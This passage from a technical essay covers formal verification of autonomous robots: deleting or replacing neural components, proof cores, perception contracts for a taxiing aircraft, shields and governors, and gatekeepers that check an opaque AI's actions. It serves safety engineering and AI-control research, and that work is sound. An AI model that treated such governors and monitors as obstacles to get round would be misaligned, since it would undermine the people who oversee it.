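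The engineers also have to decide what happens after a warning. Dennis mentions recording the violation, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode, but leaves the choice open. Stopping, the obvious fail-safe mode for a dressing robot, is not always safe. The original proof no longer applies once an assumption has failed, so the fail-safe mode needs its own requirements and a proof that does not rely on that assumption.

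## Which opaque components can be removed or replaced

Opaque components are the hardest to show to be meeting their contracts, so using fewer of them reduces the work. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for nuclear sites and other hazardous places, claims that clear specifications linked to designs help to show where opaque parts "can be eliminated" and where they are necessary. It makes this claim in one sentence and gives no data or procedure. Formal requirements do provide a procedure, but it produces bad recommendations if the requirements are incomplete.

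Whether a neural network belongs in a robot depends on two separate questions. Does the robot need what the network does? And if it does, could a program that people can read do the same job? There are three possible outcomes:

- Delete: the robot does not need the function. Engineers take the component out and put a constant wherever other parts read its output.
- Replace: the robot needs the function, but a transparent program can perform it.
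- Keep: the robot needs the function, and nobody has a transparent program that performs it well enough.

### The free-output test

To apply the free-output test, an engineer disconnects a component and lets its output take any value of the right type at every step. A model checker then searches for a trace that breaks a requirement. If no such trace exists, the requirement passes the test for that component. Formally, a requirement φ passes for component *c* of design *M* if *M*∖*c* ⊨ φ, where *M*∖*c* is the design with *c* disconnected.

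The disconnected design can produce every trace that the design could produce with any particular part in *c*'s place. If it passes, the design would therefore also pass with the original network, a badly trained network or a wire that always carries the same value. The model checker also needs no model of the network, so the test may be feasible even when nobody can verify the network itself.

The argument for deleting, replacing or keeping a component goes like this:

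1. The requirements cover everything that people need from the system.
2. If a requirement holds whatever a component outputs, it also holds when the output is constant.
3. So if every requirement passes the free-output test for a component, engineers can delete that component.
4. If a requirement fails, the design needs some constraint on the output.
5. If engineers can write that constraint down, and simple or synthesised code can meet it, the code can replace the component.
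6. Otherwise, the component stays.

The step from "any output" to "a constant output" is pure logic, but the assumption that the requirements are complete is often false.

Even if a system fails the test with arbitrary outputs from a component, it may not need that component. For example, if a component sets the speed of a robot's arms, arbitrary outputs can break a speed limit, but a constant output of zero meets it. Engineers should therefore try constants before anything more elaborate. If no constant works, they can use the traces that break the requirement to see which outputs cause the failure, which helps them write a constraint on the component's output.

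Deciding to keep a component is also less certain than deciding to delete one, because a pass proves that the requirements hold in the model, while a failed search for a transparent program doesn't rule out that one exists.

### Three learned parts in a dressing robot

The following design is an invented illustration. A dressing robot contains three neural networks:

- The tracker turns camera images into the positions of the user's hands, elbows and shoulders, or reports that it has lost the user.
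- The motion policy turns those positions and the pull on the cloth into arm movements.
- The command selector, which learned from recordings of carers, chooses at the start of a session whether to begin with the left or the right sleeve.

A short conventional program, the motor gate, sits between the motion policy and the motors. It limits the pull, and it stops the arms when the user presses a button or the tracker reports a loss. The table shows what happens to four requirements when each of the three networks in turn may output anything while the other two meet their contracts.

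| Requirement | Tracker free | Motion policy free | Command selector free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull on the sleeve never exceeds 20 newtons | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The arms are still within half a second of a press on the stop button | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The arms are still within half a second of the tracker reporting a loss | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Both sleeves are on within four minutes of consent, if the user sits still and does not press stop | Fails | Fails | Passes |

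Without the last requirement, all three networks would pass every test, and the engineer could delete them all, leaving a robot that never moves. The test is useful only if the requirements also state what the robot must achieve, preferably with a deadline.

The third requirement passes when the tracker is free. It concerns what the tracker reports, so a tracker that never reports a loss satisfies it. A requirement about a component's own output can rarely show that the system needs the component. The engineer could instead require the arms to stop within half a second of the user's elbow moving more than 10 centimetres from its reported position. That version fails when the tracker is free, because the tracker could report the wrong position for the whole session.

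The command selector passes all four tests, because the task takes less than four minutes whichever sleeve comes first. The engineer can delete it and have the robot always start with the left sleeve. This result depends on the robot reading the selector's choice only once. If the robot read it at every step, an arbitrary output could switch between left and right until the four minutes ran out. The requirement would then fail the free-output test, although a constant "left" would still meet the requirement.

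The learned motion policy has to draw the sleeve along the user's arm. An engineer could write this constraint as "the centre of the sleeve's opening stays within 3 centimetres of the line from hand to elbow to shoulder", and a conventional path planner could follow that line. But the constraint doesn't cover how cloth folds and catches, so only trials could show whether the planner gets both sleeves on in time. If it does, it can replace the learned policy, even if the policy was a minute faster. If it keeps snagging the sleeve, the policy stays until somebody improves the planner.

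The tracker must report the elbow's position to within 3 centimetres, which is just as easy to state as a constraint. But nobody has a set of explicit rules that finds an elbow in an image as well as a trained network does, so the tracker stays.

A constant elbow position could replace the tracker if users are assumed to rest their arms on fixed supports, which would keep their elbows in roughly the same place. A surgeon putting on a gown might accept the supports, but a user with a tremor might be unable to keep their arms on them, and the robot could not detect this.

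### How a program finds the parts a proof needs

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes an algorithm that uses a finished proof to identify which components can be disconnected, so an engineer does not have to disconnect each one by hand. An inductive validity core is a set of model elements that is enough to prove a property. It is minimal if removing any one of its elements would make the property false. The property still holds if an engineer turns any output outside the core into a free input and discards the equation that defines it, which is the free-output test for a single property.

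Their example is a small program that receives an input *x* at every step and calculates three values:

- *a* = *f*(*x*, previous *y*)
- *b* = |*a*|
- *y* = *b* + previous *y*

*y* starts at 0, and the property is that *y* is never negative. If *f* outputs −7 at the first step, *b* is 7 and *y* becomes 7. If *f* then outputs 3, *y* becomes 10. Whatever *f* outputs, the program adds a number that is at least zero, so *f* is not in the minimal core, and the proof would be the same if *f* were a neural network with a billion parameters.

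An older technique, static slicing, cannot remove *f* because it follows dependencies backwards, and *y* depends on *b*, which depends on *a*, which depends on *f*. In the experiments by Ghassabani and colleagues, slices were on average about 400% larger than the cores.

The algorithm works on a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that the property holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. The proof often needs extra facts, called lemmas. From there, the algorithm takes three steps:

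1. It finds the smallest *k* for which the induction works.
2. It discards lemmas that the proof can do without.
3. It gives a solver the model's equations together with the claim that the property fails at the next step. These cannot all be true, and the solver returns a small group of equations that is enough to cause the contradiction. That group is the core.

In the example, *k* is 1. The contradiction comes from four statements: the previous *y* was at least 0, *b* = |*a*|, *y* = *b* + previous *y*, and *y* is below 0. The equation for *a* is not needed.

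The researchers tested the algorithm on 476 models with provable properties. With the solver Z3, it added an average of 17% to the original proof time. The cores it produced were not always minimal. They were on average 21% larger, and in the worst case 725% larger, than those from a slower method that removes each remaining element in turn and tries to prove the property again. The slower method added about 32 times the original proof time and did not finish on some of the larger models. Proving that a core is minimal is as hard as model checking itself, so for some models no algorithm can always give an answer.

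An engineer can therefore rely more on a component's absence from a core than on its presence. The property holds without the components outside the core and, unless the core is known to be minimal, might also hold without some of those inside it.

The algorithm also needs a proof to start from, and solvers have difficulty with the non-linear arithmetic in neural networks. If a design includes a network, it is better to disconnect it and attempt the proof without it. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm can find which of the remaining parts are unnecessary. The algorithm handles only safety properties, so a requirement that the robot eventually finishes dressing the user needs a deadline first.

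### Two detectors that do the same job

A property may have several minimal cores. In *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek describe a hypothetical aircraft switch with two altimeters. The design turns a device on if either altimeter reads below a threshold. The requirement, which is weaker, is that the device must be on if both do.

The requirement has two minimal cores. Both contain the logic that combines the readings and the logic that turns on the device. One core also contains the check on the first altimeter, and the other contains the check on the second, so an engineer can delete either check but not both. Ghassabani and colleagues use "MUST elements" for those that appear in every core and "MAY elements" for those that appear in only some.

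Three more elements determine when the aircraft is high enough to turn the device off again, and they are in neither core. If the engineer deleted them because of this result, the device might stay on after the aircraft climbed. Other properties in the full model use these elements, so an engineer should delete an element only if no requirement depends on it.

The dressing robot could have a similar pair of parts. Suppose a network checks the camera images for a snagged sleeve, a simple program compares the force reading with a limit, and the robot stops if either reports a snag. If each can detect every snag in time, engineers can replace either one with a constant "no snag", but not both. They therefore have to repeat the test after every deletion.

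Listing all the minimal cores helps the engineer choose between such parts. The core with the force check contains no network, so the engineer would delete the camera detector. Ghassabani and colleagues suggest that their algorithm might find minimal sets of components that meet given requirements, but leave this to future work.

The choice changes if the robot must still stop when one detector has failed. To test this requirement, the engineer assumes that either detector may be stuck at "no snag". With both installed, the working detector still stops the robot. If one has been removed, the only detector left may be the one that fails, and the robot would keep pulling. The robot therefore needs two detectors, although a second, independent force sensor could replace the network.

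Safety engineers analyse the same situation with fault trees, which show how failures of parts can lead to failure of the whole system. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of failures that together cause the system to fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes that these sets are typically large in robust systems, so no single failure is enough. Deleting a detector shrinks the set from two failures to one. A check that covers only normal operation would miss this change.

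Finding every core is practical for many models. The altimeter model has eight elements, and the algorithm had to examine six of their 256 possible subsets. Across 475 benchmark models, finding every core added about 31 times the original proof time on average. Of these models, 394 had only one minimal core, so alternatives like the two altimeters were fairly uncommon. The benchmarks were hardware and software models, though, and results may differ for robots with deliberate redundancy.

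### A purpose nobody wrote down

In the invented dressing robot, the command selector passed every test. Suppose the engineer deletes it and the robot always starts with the left sleeve. A few weeks later, a physiotherapist reports that users with a stiff right shoulder find dressing painful. Carers usually dress the weaker arm first, because it is easier to guide into a loose garment than into one that already holds the other arm. The selector had learned this from the recordings, but nobody had written it down, so deleting the selector violated no requirement.

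The physiotherapist can now supply the missing requirement that the robot must start with the arm the user or carer has marked as weaker. The selector then fails the free-output test, and no constant output meets the requirements. But the new requirement fits in one line of code, so the engineer can replace the network with a rule instead of restoring it. The rule also has one advantage over the network, because the recordings may have included carers who started with the wrong arm.

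Ghassabani and colleagues suggest that when a proof does not use large parts of a model, the model may be wrong or the property may be weaker than its writer expected. They do not recommend deleting the unused parts. So when a component passes the free-output test, the engineer should ask the domain expert what would get worse without it. The engineer can also simulate the old and new designs side by side and show the expert the sessions in which they behave differently. In this case, the simulations would reveal the problem only if they included users with a stiff arm.

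Some purposes are hard to put into a requirement. According to the white paper, autonomous software is often developed because it can behave flexibly in unexpected ways. A list of known snags will not show the value of a motion policy that can recover from a type of snag nobody has seen before. The engineer can still write a requirement about the result, such as "the sleeve comes free within 30 seconds", and test both designs on snags that neither development team has seen.

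### Moving decisions out of the opaque part

Replacing an opaque component often means splitting it in two. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) observe that designers had often merged high-level decisions with low-level control in one large control system, genetic algorithm or neural network. They recommend moving the decisions into a separate program called a rational agent, which consists of beliefs, goals and rules and has explicit reasons for its choices. In one of their example rules, an agent that has the goal of eating, has money and has no food goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. Motion control and image recognition stay outside the agent.

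They then check the agent while allowing its incoming facts to arrive in any combination and order, as in the cruise-control check that Dennis reports, which made no assumptions. This amounts to applying the free-output test to all the perception components at once.

The properties concern what the agent believes, just as the lost-user requirement concerns what the tracker reports, so a robot that passes still depends on perception. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its overall effects. They consider this limit useful because it separates a robot that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that acts on wrong information, though the difference matters less to the person being dressed.

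Separating perception from decision still makes the opaque part smaller. A network that turns images directly into motor commands has to get both right, and an engineer who finds a fault may not know which one caused it. If the network only outputs positions, engineers can check the decisions with a model checker and concentrate their tests on the positions.

### Whether transparent models are accurate enough

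A transparent replacement must perform the opaque component's function well enough, and researchers disagree about how often one can. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that designers give up on transparent models too early. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

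Part of her argument concerns programs that explain a black box's outputs after it has produced them. If a simple explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which ones.

Rudin also argues that transparency does not generally reduce accuracy. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. A short list of rules, based only on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. She explains that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that when they do, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

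The main objection is that this depends on the kind of data. Age and number of offences are meaningful on their own, but a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin partly accepts this distinction, because her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she co-wrote, again concentrates on tabular data and partly random outcomes.

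Research on tabular data supports part of her case. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared methods on 45 datasets and found that those based on decision trees still outperformed neural networks on medium-sized tables. However, these methods combine many trees, often hundreds, which makes them harder for a person to follow than a single tree. The study is good evidence that such tasks do not need a neural network, but not that a readable model would do equally well.

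For images, Rudin and her colleagues have developed networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network might classify a bird by matching its head to one in a training photograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) reported accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without this structure. But the network still measures resemblance with learned features that people cannot interpret. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that the network can rate two image parts as similar when they do not look similar to a person. A dressing robot that used this method would show which stored image of an elbow it had matched, but an engineer could not prove that the match was correct.

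Motion and decision policies are harder to replace than models that work on tables, but easier than models that work on images. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained neural networks to play simple games and balance a pole on a cart, then used the networks to train decision trees. The trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers could prove properties of them, for example that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong. The trees received positions and speeds rather than raw images, so the result supports replacing a motion policy when a tracker supplies the positions. However, soft cloth is much harder to predict than a ball or a pole.

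These results fit the division in the dressing example. Transparent models are competitive when their input is a fairly small number of meaningful facts about the world, and opaque models have their clearest advantage in producing those facts. New methods could move this boundary in either direction, so an engineer should test a transparent model on the actual task instead of assuming it will perform worse.

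With a formal requirement, the candidate also doesn't have to match the network's accuracy, only to meet the requirement. If the deadline for dressing is four minutes, a planner that takes three and a half is good enough. A critic could reply that this makes it too easy to justify a worse robot. If the network would injure fewer people, it seems wrong to reject it because the readable program stays just below a limit that somebody chose years ago. The expert then has to decide whether to tighten the limit, and may reasonably prefer a small, measured improvement in safety to a program that engineers can read.

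### Systems built with few opaque parts

The white paper recommends using opaque statistical methods only where they are necessary. It compares choosing how to implement autonomy with choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system, and says developers should consider how easily they can understand a component, verify it and demonstrate its safety. If an opaque component is unavoidable, the paper recommends adding a simpler "governor" to check its output. It also notes that engineers can turn some machine-learned relationships into explicit rules and analyse them in the usual way, but that others are too complicated for this.

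The paper describes a common way to introduce autonomy, starting with a remote-controlled robot and handing over a few tasks at a time. This suggests using the free-output test in reverse. Engineers could start with no opaque components, find the first requirement that the design cannot meet, and add a network only for that function. They would then have a record of why each network is there. Removing networks later is harder because other parts may have come to depend on them.

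DAISY, a prototype for triage in hospital emergency departments, shows how much a transparent design can do. Farrell and colleagues summarise it in their workshop report. A robot collects a patient's vital signs, demographic details, reported symptoms and where on the body those symptoms occur. A program then applies rules that clinicians specified, and suggests possible diagnoses, investigations, simple treatments and referrals. A clinician makes the final decision. The developers worked with clinicians and patients from hospitals in York and Scarborough, and made the reasoning examinable so that clinicians could compare it with their own.

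DAISY's designers could have trained a network on past cases but chose rules from the start, so the system avoids an opaque component rather than removing one. It shows that clinicians and engineers can build a rule-based triage assistant, but not yet that the assistant works as well as the alternatives. The workshop report does not compare DAISY's accuracy with that of a learned model, and it lists evaluation with real patients and acceptance by regulators as open problems.

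People can inspect and edit a transparent component such as DAISY's rules about conduct. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) prints a sample of these rules in SLEEC form. One requires DAISY to examine the patient within 30 minutes of meeting the user, unless the patient is stressed. Another forbids the examination for patients of a certain religion, unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. Depending on how long the ban lasts, the two rules may conflict for a calm patient of that religion who is not an emergency case. A nurse can notice this by reading the rules, and an engineer can change one of them without affecting the rest, whereas they could not do this with the weights of a neural network.

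The workshop report also gives some idea of how systems outside healthcare are built. Participants discussed 11 case studies, and a table in the report lists machine learning as "not central" in eight of them, including the debris-grasping robot, a drone for inspecting mines, a domestic robot assistant and DAISY itself. The table gives a specific use for machine learning in only two cases, and both are perception. An underwater vehicle uses neural networks to interpret sonar images, and a fire-fighting drone uses vision and thermal perception. The remaining case is a nuclear inspection robot, where, according to the table, the sector's requirements constrain the use of machine learning.

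These 11 systems are not a representative sample. The participants came mostly from research communities that work on formal verification and rational agents, so they are likely to study systems that suit those methods. The systems may also still use machine learning in a less central role. They show that engineers can build autonomous systems for varied jobs without relying mainly on machine learning, but not what proportion of all autonomous systems could be built this way. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic and learned methods as a compromise, because symbolic methods are often easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better to larger problems.

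Neither the 11 summaries nor the white paper describes a team that deleted or replaced an opaque component because of a formal specification. To measure the effect, researchers could take several existing robots, count their opaque components, formalise the requirements with domain experts, apply the free-output test and count again. They would also have to compare the old and new robots on the original task, including cases the requirements do not mention. Otherwise, a robot that had lost something like the rule about the weaker arm would count as a success.

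## What to require of an opaque component that stays

The dressing robot cannot do without its tracker, so engineers need a requirement for it. They cannot formalise the obvious one, that the tracker find the user's elbow in every image, because no formula over pixels defines an elbow, or a pedestrian. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a thesis from the University of Illinois, points out that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 10^362,000 possible values. Developers therefore define the task by examples. People label a set of images, and training adjusts the network until it mostly agrees with the labels. The labels define the right answer only for those images.

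Hsieh avoids part of the problem by treating the camera and the network as one module. The module's input is the real scene and its output is a position, so "the reported elbow position is within 3 centimetres of the real one" is a clear requirement. Engineers can test it in a laboratory by putting markers on the user's sleeve. They still need a reason for choosing 3 centimetres instead of 1 or 10.

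Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend specifying the whole system first. "The vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easier to formalise than "the network recognises every object", and engineers can then derive the network's requirements from it. This also shows which errors matter. For example, if the tracker misplaces the elbow by 8 centimetres while the arms are parked, the error harms nobody.

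Working backwards is difficult because different parts of a system involve different kinds of things. Leahy and colleagues' example, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", involves sensor signals, a decision and the physics of braking.

### An aircraft that follows a painted line

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automate this backward step for an experimental aircraft-taxiing system. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a picture of the taxiway how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

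The simplest model divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. The analysis goes like this:

1. **Leave the network out.** The camera and network disappear from the model, and the estimate may take any of the nine values at every step, as in the free-output test.
2. **Find the failures.** A program searches the 99 states of the controller and aircraft for every sequence of estimates that ends in a violation.
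3. **Hide what a monitor could not observe.** A monitor on the aircraft can read the estimates but not the true position. If the same estimates could lead to a safe state or a violation, the analysis counts them as a violation.
4. **Delete the failing steps.** What remains is a small state machine that accepts only safe sequences of estimates.

This machine has seven states. The researchers also build a version that includes the true positions, and prove that it is the weakest possible condition. With C for the controller and aircraft, N for the camera and network, A for the condition and P for the safety requirements:

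N ⊨ A if and only if C ∥ N ⊨ P

The symbol ∥ means that the two run together. A network meets the condition exactly when it keeps the aircraft safe, so the condition never rules out a safe network.

When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, any of the nine estimates is safe for one step. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is too far right, the controller steers left, and the aircraft enters the left strip pointing left. Then only the three estimates that make the controller steer right are safe.

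The analysis also produces requirements for single images. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network is allowed to report that correctly, or to report that the aircraft is on the right and pointing roughly straight, or in the centre and pointing right. The last two answers are wrong, but all three make the controller steer left. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industrial partner uses these results to help work out requirements for the network.

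A finer model is still manageable. With 101 strips, the network has 303 possible outputs and the rest of the system has 92,709 states. The program took 82 seconds to produce a condition with 301 states.

The condition depends on the model of the aircraft, in which each command has exactly one effect. A monitor that reads only the estimates therefore calculates where the aircraft should be from the commands those estimates cause. If a gust pushes the real aircraft sideways, the calculated position will be wrong, and the monitor may accept an estimate that steers the aircraft off the taxiway.

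### How often the network meets the condition

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet always meets the condition, so the researchers used the condition as a monitor that aborts the run when an estimate breaks it. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never violates either safety requirement in the model. However, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

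To calculate these probabilities, they needed to know how the network errs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares the network's output with the true position in 11,108 images, using five strips instead of three. The network chose the right strip in 62% of images and the right heading range in 70%. The researchers then added a check on the network's internal values to reject images the network was likely to misread. It rejected 18% of the images, and accuracy on the rest rose to 66% for strips and 76% for heading ranges.

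The network gives the wrong side of the centre line for eight images in the paper's table, two of which pass the check, although the paper reports that this never happens. The network also classified 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right as pointing left. A controller can recover from many small errors, but it steers the wrong way if left and right are swapped.

Average accuracy over all images can hide large differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They then assumed at least a 0.9 probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight, and calculated the worst-case probability that it strays too far from the line during two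 periods of 20 steps each.

| Light in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A domain expert who knows airports has to say which conditions matter, and Watson and colleagues assume that this expert will list them and supply images of each.

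Even the separate figures are optimistic in one respect, because the model draws a new random error at every step. In practice, a skid mark or a low sun may stay in view for many steps and cause the same error each time.

### Perception contracts

Researchers at Illinois developed a related method that uses perception contracts. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract M as a map from each true state *x* to the set M(*x*) of outputs that perception may produce. The real network's output must fall inside M(*x*) in the environments the contract covers, and the system must stay safe whichever value in that set perception returns.

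For the dressing robot, M(*x*) could contain every position within 3 centimetres of the true elbow. Engineers can try to prove the safety part with ordinary tools, because the set replaces the network in the proof. They can only test, not prove, that the network's outputs stay inside the set. Hsieh used simulations to estimate how well such sets fit the real networks in a lane-following car, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and a formation of drones.

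The contract can exclude conditions in which the network's errors are too large. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) does this for a landing aircraft and a drone that flies through gates. Its algorithm finds the conditions in which the flight is safe, and can also discover risky ones, such as a low sun. A pilot could probably have identified this risk, but may not know how low the sun can be before a particular network's errors become too large.

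A robot in operation knows the reported position but not the true one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore describes contracts that estimate the error in a reported value so that the controller can allow for it. If the tracker's error may be 5 centimetres in dim light, the robot can keep 5 centimetres further away.

The taxiing condition needs no images and applies to any network, even one not yet trained. An Illinois contract comes from data about a particular network, so it is more realistic but specific to that network and data. Neither gives a probability of harm when the network breaks the rule. Watson and colleagues call this a weakness of contracts and prefer to model the errors directly.

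### What a bound of 0.9 allows

Requirement S07_a for the dressing robot expresses "a high level of accuracy" as a probability of at least 0.9 of detecting a potential collision. As written, its "immediately" timing cancels the bound, so the figures below assume the engineer has corrected the timing. If detections are independent, the chance of detecting all of *n* potential collisions is at least 0.9^*n*.

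| Potential collisions | Chance of detecting all at 0.9 | Chance of detecting all at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.980 |

A detector that only just meets the bound will therefore miss at least one of ten potential collisions about 65% of the time. A user who fidgets could easily cause ten potential collisions in a week.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the detector misses every user in a black jumper, 10% of all users, and always detects everyone else. Its average detection rate is still 0.9, but the users in black get no protection. A laboratory trial that reports only the average would pass this detector. The corrected formula requires 0.9 in every state of the model where a collision threatens, so it would reject the detector, but only if someone thought to include jumper colour in the model.

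Chakraborty and colleagues took the figure of 0.9 from their expert's laboratory experience. It may describe what a detector can achieve in the laboratory, but that doesn't make it safe. A better starting point is the harm people are prepared to accept. If the expert wants at least a 99% chance of detecting all of ten potential collisions, the detector may miss only about one in 1,000.

A higher success rate is much harder to demonstrate. To support a rate of 0.9 with 95% confidence, a team needs 29 independent trials without a miss, and to support 0.999 it needs about 3,000. Road testing is slow for the same reason. Hsieh cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover about 8.8 billion miles to show that they match the fatality rate of human drivers.

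The expert can also ask for a second safeguard, such as a limit on the arm's force. Suppose one harmful contact in 1,000 sessions is acceptable, and each session has ten potential collisions. Then at most one in 10,000 potential collisions may cause harm. If the detector misses one in ten, the force limit has to prevent harm in all but one in 1,000 of those it misses. The force limit is simpler than the detector, so engineers have a better chance of showing that it meets this figure. This calculation does not hold if one cause, such as a power fault, can disable both safeguards.

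### Governors and shields

The motor gate in the dressing robot is a governor of the kind that *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends. A governor can prevent violations that a runtime monitor would only report.

A shield is a governor that a program derives from a formal requirement and a model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for systems that learn by trial and error. The program solves the same kind of game as a realisability check and keeps only the states from which the system can stay safe for ever. At each step, the shield lets the learned component choose any action that leads to one of those states. It can either list the safe actions before the component chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

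For the dressing robot, a governor could keep the gripper away from the user's face. Let *d* be the reported gap, ε the largest error in that gap, *v* the speed that the motion policy requests, *b* the braking rate and *t* the reaction time. The governor permits the speed if:

*d* − ε ≥ *v*²/2*b* + *vt*

With the braking figures used earlier, the arm needs a gap of 6 centimetres at 0.2 metres per second. An error of up to 3 centimetres in the reported gap raises this to 9 centimetres. If the reported gap is 8 centimetres, the governor cuts the speed to about 0.18 metres per second. If the user may lean forward at 0.1 metres per second during the half-second it takes to stop, the arm needs another 5 centimetres.

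The motion policy can be completely opaque, because the inequality holds whatever the policy requests. But the governor moves the problem to the tracker, which supplies *d* and may be following the wrong object. The proof needs a true upper limit on ε, and nobody can supply one for every image.

Some safeguards don't use the camera. The robot can limit its speed using position sensors in its joints, and how hard it pulls using a force sensor. Rafiq and colleagues describe a design in which a validated low-level controller monitors contact forces and responds when the user reports pain, while a separate higher-level program decides how the dressing should proceed. Engineers should put the most important limits where perception cannot disable them. However, a force limit acts only after contact, so it cannot replace the tracker in protecting an eye.

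A monitor on the network's outputs can act earlier than a shield. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that their monitor stops a bad estimate before the controller uses it, whereas a shield responds only to a bad action. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, argues that preventing and removing faults before deployment is often not enough for safety-critical perception. With any monitor, engineers also have to decide what the robot does after a warning.

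### What neural-network verification can prove

The most complete proofs concern small networks whose inputs have a clear meaning. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One property concerned situations where the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Engineers could describe these situations as a range for each input, and the tool then checked every combination of values in those ranges.

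For images, tools usually prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount at each pixel. By 2024, the best tools could prove this for some networks with millions of parameters, one image at a time. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers verified the networks that interpret sonar images for an underwater inspection vehicle.

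Local robustness is useful against faint noise, but it gives little assurance when a user turns round or puts on a different jumper, because that changes many pixels by a large amount. It also does not guarantee that the answer is right, since a tracker that reports "no user" for every image is robust.

Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verification tools could handle only networks of modest size and covered only part of the input space. Watson and colleagues still reported a similar size limit in 2025 and added that realistic sensors are hard to model.

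### Robots that take instructions from language models

Suppose a large language model talks to the user and chooses the dressing robot's next action from a fixed list: grasp, pull, pause, release or speak. Engineers can write formal requirements on those actions, such as "always (if *pull* then *consent active*)". A governor can block every *pull* when consent is not active, so the requirement holds whatever the model outputs and passes the free-output test.

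This depends on what sets *consent active*. If the language model decides from the conversation whether the user has agreed, the proposition again depends on the opaque component. The model might treat "go on, then, if you must" as consent. The robot could instead ask the user to press a button, although some users cannot press one.

The list of actions matters just as much, because engineers can analyse the limited effect of "pull by up to 2 centimetres", but "run this program" could do almost anything. Permitted actions can also add up to harm. Twenty small pulls may twist a shoulder that one would not, so the formal requirements have to cover sequences and totals as well as single actions.

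Most requirements on what the model says to the user are hard to formalise, for example that the robot should explain a delay clearly and should not pressure a tired person to continue. An engineer can formalise a few proxies, such as a maximum length or a required phrase, but a message can satisfy all of them and still be bullying. People therefore have to judge samples of the conversations, and their judgements are evidence about those samples. The safest design gives the conversation as little control over the motors as the task allows.

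### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The AI can stay opaque because the verifier checks its proposed actions.

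In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this idea. ARIA planned to use advanced AI to help build the world models and proofs, and to place a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the system it controls, such as an electricity grid. The gatekeeper has much the same role as the dressing robot's governor.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about a model, not the physical world. He argues that for the threats that worry people most, nobody can build an accurate enough model or measure the world well enough to use it. For example, proving that a drug is harmless would require a model of the human body that does not exist.

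Supporters can reply that a useful guarantee does not need a perfect model, because a model can include a wide range of possible behaviour and the verifier can then give a cautious bound. In the taxiing study, for example, the specification is two limits and the simplest world model has only nine combinations of position and heading, yet the study produces a useful requirement for a network that nobody can analyse in full. This works because an aircraft on a taxiway has few ways to go wrong. Dickson's objection is much stronger for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, where even the list of relevant facts is open-ended. The proposal also needs a specification of harm, and experts already struggle to specify when a robot should let go of a sleeve.

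### What aviation and road-vehicle standards ask

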